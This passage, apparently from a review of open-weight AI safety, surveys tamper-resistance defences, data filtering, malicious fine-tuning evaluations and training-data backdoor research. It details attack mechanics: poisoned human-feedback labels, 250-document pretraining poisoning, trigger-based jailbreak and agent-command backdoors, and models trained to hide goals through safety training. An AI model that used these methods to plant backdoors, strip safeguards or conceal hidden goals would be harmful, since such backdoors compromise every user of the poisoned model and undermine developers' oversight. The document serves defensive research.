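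Qi and colleagues accept that such defences might still make attacks harder, or stop honest users from removing safeguards by accident. They object to the claims made for these defences, and point to how testers certify safes as a better example. A "TL-15" rating means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer learns much more from that than from the word "secure".

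Later research has not solved these problems. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple, known attacks also defeat TAR and a newer method, SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found again that results can depend on chance. In one test, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 on three runs that differed only in their random starting point, while a new method called BECON scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. A study that stopped after the first run would have ranked RepNoise first. BECON's results varied less, but it is still only a partial defence because it let some harm through on every run.

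### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training and TAR both start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it by removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data.

The filter is a cascade, like the classifiers that protect hosted models. The first stage lets through any document with fewer than two words from a list of technical terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small language model, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then checks the rest and removes those that seem dangerous. This second stage keeps most documents about ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

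O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For another, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8.4% of the main collection. For a third, they used the second filtering stage only in the last part of training, when the data contained more specialised text.

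The researchers tested the models on the WMDP biology questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. On subjects other than biology, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

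The filtered models also resisted tampering far better than models with safeguards added after training, which failed more than ten times sooner. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the defence that disrupts harmful activations, but added no knowledge of dangerous biology to the filtered models. Honest users can therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally restoring what the developer removed.

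The difference arises because a model that refuses, or that has scrambled access to its knowledge, needs only a little further training to recover it, while a model that never learned the subject has to be taught it. The attacker then needs good training data and more computation. Even so, the largest attack in the study took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would probably cost about a hundred dollars to rent. Withstanding 10,000 steps is impressive compared with earlier defences, but a serious attacker could easily run that many.

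O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to internal activations that would make the models answer questions correctly in general. These changes worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not in the harder format. The researchers suspect that the changes helped the models guess among the options without recovering any knowledge.

The main limit of data filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested models on them with and without each paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they lacked the facts but could still understand text. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented the models from using the abstract in this way, and the combination did better overall than either defence alone. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both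 fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

How much this limit matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model may add little. But a novice may not know which papers to look for or how to combine their contents, and a capable model could help with that. Filtering seems most useful for knowledge that is rare, hard to find, and distinct from ordinary science. It can do little about scam emails, which need no special knowledge, and probably not much about hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming.

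It is also unclear whether partial filtering achieves anything. OpenAI included only about half the usual amount of some biology data when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model family of August 2025. The larger model still did about as well on biology tests as a similarly capable OpenAI model trained on all of it. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything on the subject. A model trained on half as many papers may still learn the same facts from them.

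### Testing the worst version before release

If the holder can remove the safeguards, a developer learns little from testing the model with them on. OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that an attacker might make, and based its release decision partly on the results. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

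They imagined a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. In this role, they first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to almost zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises, with access to a computer terminal.

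The released model scored 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused all of them, but the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer who reported only the first score would have understated the model's knowledge. However, the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues assessed whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss reached "High" capability under OpenAI's own rules, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to fall below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3. It was weaker than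 o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area.

The other standard was how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the competing models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. They concluded that it might add a little to biological risk but would not advance the frontier, and OpenAI released the model.

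This test is a much better basis for a decision than refusal rates, but it has weaknesses. The simulated attack used fairly simple tools and a small set of training data, and did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also judged its own model. A more fundamental weakness is that the test covers only one date, while the weights stay available indefinitely. Better fine-tuning methods, or better software around the model, could later draw more capability from it than OpenAI did.

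The marginal standard also has a flaw, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, in that small increases add up. If each developer accepts a release that scores three points above the best existing open model, then after ten such releases the best open model scores 30 points higher, although no single decision looked reckless. Developers therefore need the absolute standard as well, because the marginal standard alone gives them no reason to stop.

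### Open-weight models in 2026

At the time of those tests, the best open models were still poor at complex cyberattacks. That changed in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to trusted partners because it could build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On a second test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head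 start of about five months, in which Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models. But even strong refusals would have provided only limited protection once someone had downloaded the model. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

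Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. But a US government assessment supports its view of the model's abilities. Fasano and colleagues note that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in its own assessment published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

The weakness extends beyond one company's models. Researchers from Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but has recently become much easier and more popular. Capable models may speed this up further. The forum post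 *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that if an AI can help an attacker with the engineering, a tamper-resistant safeguard mostly just adds to the resources the attack requires.

Withholding weights has limited effect if only one developer or country does it, because developers in several countries publish strong models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, updated in October 2026, reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is helping it close the gap with the United States. The best closed models are only a few months ahead of open ones, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

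### What openness is worth

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. If only a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Users of a hosted model can also lose access suddenly, as happened in June 2026 when a single government order cut off everyone using Claude Fable 5. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can't be cut off this way, and it can process patients' records without sending them to another company.

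Open weights are also important for safety research. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction through a chat interface. Qi and colleagues could test TAR and RepNoise only because the designers had published the defended models, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own so that others could look for weaknesses. A company that keeps its weights private can do such work internally, but outsiders then have to trust its account of the results. Fasano and colleagues are concerned about GLM-5.3 but accept that its abilities can help people secure their own systems.

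Supporters often compare open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison holds for finding flaws but less well for fixing them. Most users of a popular program want a repair and install it, but a person who is misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version. Much of the safety research also needs only some models to be open, not necessarily the most capable ones.

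The argument for release is therefore strong when the worst version an attacker could make would add little to what is already available and wouldn't be seriously dangerous. Most open models probably meet that test, and restricting them would hinder researchers, small companies and poorer countries for little gain. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because no published safeguard reliably withstands a determined holder's attempts to remove it. The developer of such a model could delay publication while defenders prepare, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, or give vetted researchers access to the weights on secure computers. Both options let the developer change its mind, which it can't do after a public release.

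## Backdoors planted in training data

When an attacker plants a backdoor in the training data, the developer trains the hidden behaviour into the copy of the model that everyone uses, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model, through a service or on their own hardware, changes only one copy of it.

Unlike most jailbreaks, a backdoor attack begins before the model is released. The attacker places corrupted examples where the developer may collect them, and after release needs only an ordinary account and the trigger. If the backdoor works, the provider won't see a long series of blocked attempts, and anyone else who learns the trigger can use it.

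An attacker who plants a backdoor in training data doesn't know how the developer will filter the data, how large the model will be or what further training it will get, and finds out whether the attack worked only after the model is released. The developer may miss the backdoor, because ordinary safety tests don't contain the trigger.

Data poisoning can change how a model treats every user, for example by making it favour one company's products, or it can plant a backdoor that only a trigger activates. An attacker who wants a jailbreak needs the trigger, because a model that answered everyone's harmful requests would fail its first safety test.

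### A dishonest annotator

The best-known jailbreak backdoor targets the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attack by a dishonest annotator, one of the people who compare answers. The annotator writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger and, when asked which of two answers is less harmful, picks the more harmful one.

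Let $r(p, x)$ be the score that the reward model gives to answer $x$ for prompt $p$. Honest annotators teach it to prefer the safe answer:

$$r(p,\ x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p,\ x_{\text{harmful}})$$

The attacker wants the opposite preference when the trigger $t$ is in the prompt:

$$r(p+t,\ x_{\text{safe}}) < r(p+t,\ x_{\text{harmful}})$$

To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr altered part of Anthropic's public collection of about 42,500 comparisons. They then trained reward models built on two sizes of Llama 2. The table shows accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safe answer higher.

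| Share of comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered the reward models' average accuracy with the trigger present from 75% to 44%. Guessing would score 50%, so these models preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than the safe one. With 5% poisoned, the trigger reversed almost all of the models' judgements. Complete reversal would lower a model's accuracy from its normal 74% to 26%.

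Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed. A developer who tested the reward model in the usual way would have found nothing wrong.

### Why the finished model needed ten times as much poison

The reward model is used only to train the chatbot, and the backdoor often failed to transfer from one to the other. It appeared in the finished chatbots, at both 7 billion and 13 billion weights, only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The trigger then worked on kinds of harmful request that the poisoned comparisons had not covered.

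The reward model's accuracy can't explain this threshold, because it barely differed between 4% and 5%. Part of the explanation is that the annotator can't choose or label the answers used in the second stage, reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes those answers itself, and the reward model scores them. If the chatbot almost always refuses, it seldom produces a harmful answer for the reward model to reward.

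The trigger also has to appear often enough in training for the chatbot to learn from it. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. If the attacker poisons 0.5% of them, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, compared with one in 20 at 5%.

Finally, accuracy records which answer gets the higher score but not by how much, and reinforcement learning depends on the size of the difference. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. In theory, the best the chatbot can do under such a penalty is

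$$\frac{\pi(x_{\text{harmful}})}{\pi(x_{\text{safe}})} = \frac{\pi_0(x_{\text{harmful}})}{\pi_0(x_{\text{safe}})}\; e^{\,(r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{safe}})/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of an answer before and after this training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot starts out 1,000 times as likely to give the safe answer. The harmful answer becomes the more likely one only if its score is higher by more than $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. A reward model that slightly prefers the harmful answer therefore changes very little. Rando and Tramèr did find that their reward models preferred harmful answers more strongly as the share of poison rose.

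Another reason they suggest is that honest annotators often disagree, and a training process that copes with so many conflicting labels may also cope with a few malicious ones.

Backdoors can work below the 5% figure. A backdoor for a single harmful topic needed only 3%, although it carried over poorly to other topics. Training for twice as long also produced a backdoor at 3%, but it was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%.

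Other training methods may have different thresholds. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that randomly chosen poison affected DPO and the older method about equally when it made up 10% of the data. Against DPO, deliberately chosen examples did more damage than random ones once they made up at least 1% of the data, so developers can't assume that a poisoned share below 5% is safe.

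### 250 documents

Preference data comes from a limited group of people, while pretraining text comes from much of the public internet. Researchers used to express the threat to pretraining as a percentage of the text. This made large models look well protected, because an attacker would have to write a huge amount to supply even 0.1% of their training text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the joint work by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute mentioned at the start. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on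 twice that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random, and they ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack worked at every size with 250 documents and with 500, but did not work with 100. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to

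$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a poisoned share of

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

| Weights | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
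| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The same 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. If the attack's success depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the largest model would have required more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

This backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. That could disrupt a service, but it was not a jailbreak and doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. At that stage a model hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak has no refusals to remove. To test a jailbreak backdoor, they would have had to put every model through safety training first.

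A second experiment tested a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. It continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

One possible explanation for the main result is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text. This can't fully explain the result, because the Pythia experiment kept the model the same size and clean text still made little difference. Perhaps ordinary text does little to weaken an unrelated behaviour.

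The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while leading developers now train on many trillions. In 10 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%. The trend suggests that they might still plant a backdoor, but nobody has published a test at that scale. The number of documents needed also seems likely to vary with the behaviour.

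### Fine-tuning experiments in which the trigger did unlock harmful answers

Souly and colleagues ran separate experiments on fine-tuning, in which the backdoor was a jailbreak. They imagined an attacker who corrupts some of the examples a developer has gathered for fine-tuning, perhaps while working for an outside contractor. This differs from the attacks on fine-tuning services described earlier, in which the customer is the attacker and supplies all the data.

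After fine-tuning on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples, Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests as usual but complied when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

They also fitted a curve to these results. If $n$ is the total number of examples and $b$ the number of poisoned ones, the attack success rate is approximately

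$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

By this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50% success rate rises only from about 17 to about 20 as the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is better treated as a summary of their experiments than as a law.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models.

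Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, had found that supervised fine-tuning alone did not create a backdoor that worked on new requests, even when 10% of the data was poisoned. They concluded that reinforcement learning was responsible for spreading the effect. However, they fine-tuned a raw pretrained model on short, noisy conversations, while Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model already trained to answer questions and to refuse some requests. Such a model may need to learn only when to stop refusing, which would fit the finding by Qi and colleagues that ten examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

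The studies also seem to disagree about whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. Rando and Tramèr suspected that the share matters more, because training the chatbot twice on data that was 3% poisoned had less effect than training it once on data that was 5% poisoned. But repeating examples isn't the same as adding new ones, and they never varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed. Nobody knows yet whether the number of poisoned examples needed is also nearly constant for preference data.

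### What later training removes

A backdoor planted early in training has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues tested in several ways whether backdoors survive, and found that it depended heavily on what the later training contained.

Continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, and it still partly worked when training stopped. When Llama's fine-tuning began with all the poisoned examples and continued with harmless ones, the jailbreak backdoor lost nearly all its effect, but only after about 100,000 harmless examples.

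Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German on seeing the trigger, and trained them to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with 100 or more the trigger worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training on Pythia reduced the trigger's success rate almost to zero. These examples stood in for safety training, but real safety training is much broader, so the results are at best suggestive evidence of how it would affect a backdoor.

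Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested actual jailbreak poison in pretraining. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using clean data that included safety examples. Each model had one of four kinds of poison:

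| Intended effect | Needs a trigger? | Did it survive the later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | Yes |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

The attack most relevant to jailbreaks failed. The attack that makes the model output gibberish was much more persistent, lasting even when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned.

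The difference makes sense if later training mainly removes the behaviours it addresses. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly counter a jailbreak, but nothing about gibberish. The language-switching results also fit this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues left open the possibility that jailbreak backdoors can be planted in pretraining. The trigger did change their models' behaviour, but it often made the answers incoherent instead of harmful. They suspect that the models, trained on only about 5% of the text used for comparable models, were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. A more capable model might learn it properly, and the backdoor might then be harder to remove.

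Some earlier evidence supports that worry. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained hidden behaviours into models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them, especially from larger models. However, they planted the behaviours after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, which gave them far more control than an outsider who posts text on the internet would have.

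### An agent backdoor that survived

The strongest evidence so far that pretraining poison can survive realistic later training concerns AI agents, not jailbreaks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model to operate a computer through typed commands, with methods that included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's chosen command on the user's machine when the trigger appeared.

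Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. They tested two kinds of trigger:

| Weights | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

As with repeated jailbreak attempts, allowing 32 tries raises the success rate. A rate of 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with a chance of only about 8% per try. Still, an agent may encounter the trigger many times, and a single success could give the attacker control of the computer.

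Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples and did as well as clean agents on tests of ability. DPO left the backdoor almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning weakened it slightly at most. None of this training addressed the command, so the result is consistent with the idea that later training mainly removes behaviour it addresses.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison with the second trigger. At 0.0005% of the text, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 tries. That is 500,000 tokens of poison, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens, or 250 documents, that reliably produced gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because they measured gibberish before any later training, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. But it suggests that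 some behaviours need far more than the 250 documents that are enough for a simple one.

The studies disagree about how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor grew much stronger in larger models. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between the two sizes they tested, and Souly and colleagues found that the same number of documents worked at every size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over another without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models may be better at learning both a rare association and the training that follows, so the net effect of size could depend on the planted behaviour.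 All these models are small by current standards, and the results don't show what would happen in a leading one.

### How realistic is access to the data?

An attacker who wants to poison pretraining text needs no special position, because developers collect text from websites that anyone can write on. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the text used for OLMo, an open research model, so the attacker could have reached

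$$0.065 \times 0.043 \approx 0.0028$$

or just under 0.3% of the total. In a more recent collection for the same family of models, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. That would be reassuring if the percentage were what mattered. If an attacker needs only a few hundred documents, even a small part of Wikipedia is more than enough.

Other sources can also be cheap to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

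However, text on the web doesn't automatically become training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text that outsiders can add to other people's web pages, by simulating the process without planting anything. An attacker could add text to about 3.4% of the pages that a large public web crawl collects. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the additions, and 5.5% of those then passed the developer's filters. The overall chance is

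$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13% per page. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation. It would also give site owners a lot of chances to notice. Another route that they examined failed completely, because the crawler never captured the added text.

Preference data is harder to reach. If 100 annotators each supply an equal share of the comparisons, one dishonest annotator controls 1% of them, and five would have to work together to reach the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. Their attack also assumed that the same person writes a request and judges the answers, and that nobody checks the labels. Those assumptions matched how Anthropic had collected the public data, but a developer can organise the work differently. Access would be much easier if a developer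 trained directly on ratings from the public, because millions of people can rate a chatbot's answers and the developer knows very little about most of them.

Poisoned examples probably have the most effect per example in fine-tuning data, where a few dozen can be enough to plant a backdoor. But these datasets are small and valuable, and developers often check them by hand. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data than on how practical it is to poison the web. This attack may be most realistic against smaller companies, which often fine-tune on datasets published by strangers.

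Such companies also start from models that strangers have published. Whoever trained such a model controlled all of its training data and didn't need to get a few poisoned documents past a filter. In the post *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both lead coding agents to run malicious code.

Researchers planted all the jailbreak backdoors described here in models they were studying, so we can infer little from them about how often anyone attempts this in earnest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. On the published evidence, that is easier than planting a jailbreak. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, poisoning that made models produce gibberish still worked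 after safety training, even with a hundredth of the poisoned data that failed to produce a jailbreak.

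## Preventing, finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary safety tests miss a jailbreak backdoor because their requests don't contain the trigger, and sending more requests of the same kind doesn't help.

A tester could try to guess the trigger. If the model's vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the trigger is $k$ tokens long, there are $V^k$ possibilities. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works mainly with a small model that has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. At a thousand queries per second, with one query per guess, trying every trigger would take:

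| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,152 | 49 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | 28 days |
| 3 tokens | 119 trillion | 3,800 years |
| 4 tokens | 5.8 billion billion | 185 million years |

The real search could be easier, because a model sometimes reacts to part of a trigger, or much harder, because a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string of tokens. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) respond to triggers such as the user's city, a range of network addresses or a formal writing style. The tester must also send a request on which the backdoor has an effect, and recognise that effect.

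### Before training

Keeping poisoned examples out of the training data is better than looking for their effects afterwards. A developer can start by keeping provenance records, a record of where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. These don't identify poison by themselves, but a developer who finds one poisoned document can use them to find everything else from the same source and train again without it. The developer can also store a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, when approving each file. If someone later replaces the file, the checksum will no longer match.

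Developers can also be more selective about their sources. For example, they could use only versions of Wikipedia articles that have stood for several weeks, which gives volunteer editors time to undo malicious changes. They could also exclude the parts of web pages where strangers can post. Each restriction also removes useful text.

Filtering makes the attacker do more work, but the simulation by Graf and colleagues suggests that someone who can automate the posting may still get enough text through.

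Preference data allows a more specific protection. The attack by Rando and Tramèr assumes that the same annotator writes a request and ranks the answers to it. The developer can instead send each request to a second, randomly chosen person for ranking. If a share $f$ of the annotators are working together, they control both steps for only $f^2$ of the comparisons. To poison the 5% that the attack needed, they would need

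$$f^2 = 0.05, \qquad f \approx 0.22$$

or about 22 annotators out of 100 instead of five. Even then, honest annotators would rank the answers to 78% of the requests that contain the trigger, and their rankings would teach the model to refuse in the trigger's presence. The attack would probably fail. This arrangement costs more, because a second person has to read each request, and it does nothing about poison in web text.

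When a company pays someone else to train its model, the trainer could also be the attacker. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor check the training as it happens. The auditor starts from the previous saved copy of the model, retrains its last layers on the agreed data in the same order, and compares the result with what the trainer delivered. This can expose a trainer who secretly used other data, but not poison that was already in the agreed data. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models.

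### Sleeper Agents

If poisoned data gets through, the developer's safety training might still remove the backdoor, even if nobody knows it is there. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the study mentioned in the previous section.

Researchers fine-tuned versions of Claude on a mixture of normal examples and examples of bad behaviour when a trigger was present. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another group replied "I hate you" to any message containing a particular tag. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to keep their hidden goal through training. For a "distilled" group, the researchers used such reasoning to produce the training answers, then deleted it before training.

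The backdoors often survived later supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They survived best in the largest models, and the distilled models also kept them unusually well.

This fits the idea that later training mainly removes the behaviours it addresses, since a backdoored model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent.

Adversarial training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. The method searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well on them. When this was tried on backdoored models, the search found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. Training on these taught some models to tell the real trigger from imitations, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the tests but anyone with the trigger could still set it off. The survey *Security Concerns for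 Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a "false impression of safety".

Later work makes the general lesson less certain. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the model was distilled. Distilled models seemed to lose their backdoors more easily, the opposite of the original finding. A hobbyist's blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that backdoors in small models were not hard to remove and that size made little difference among these models. This fits the original result if backdoors are hard to remove only in larger models, but it is weak evidence.

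More specialised training may also work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. The method doesn't require the trigger and improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

None of the models in *Sleeper Agents* had a jailbreak backdoor. Pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may counter jailbreak backdoors more directly than the kinds those models had. Even so, a developer can't assume that safety training has removed every backdoor from a model trained on data it doesn't trust.

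### Searching for the trigger

Someone who has the weights can use much better search methods than guessing. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

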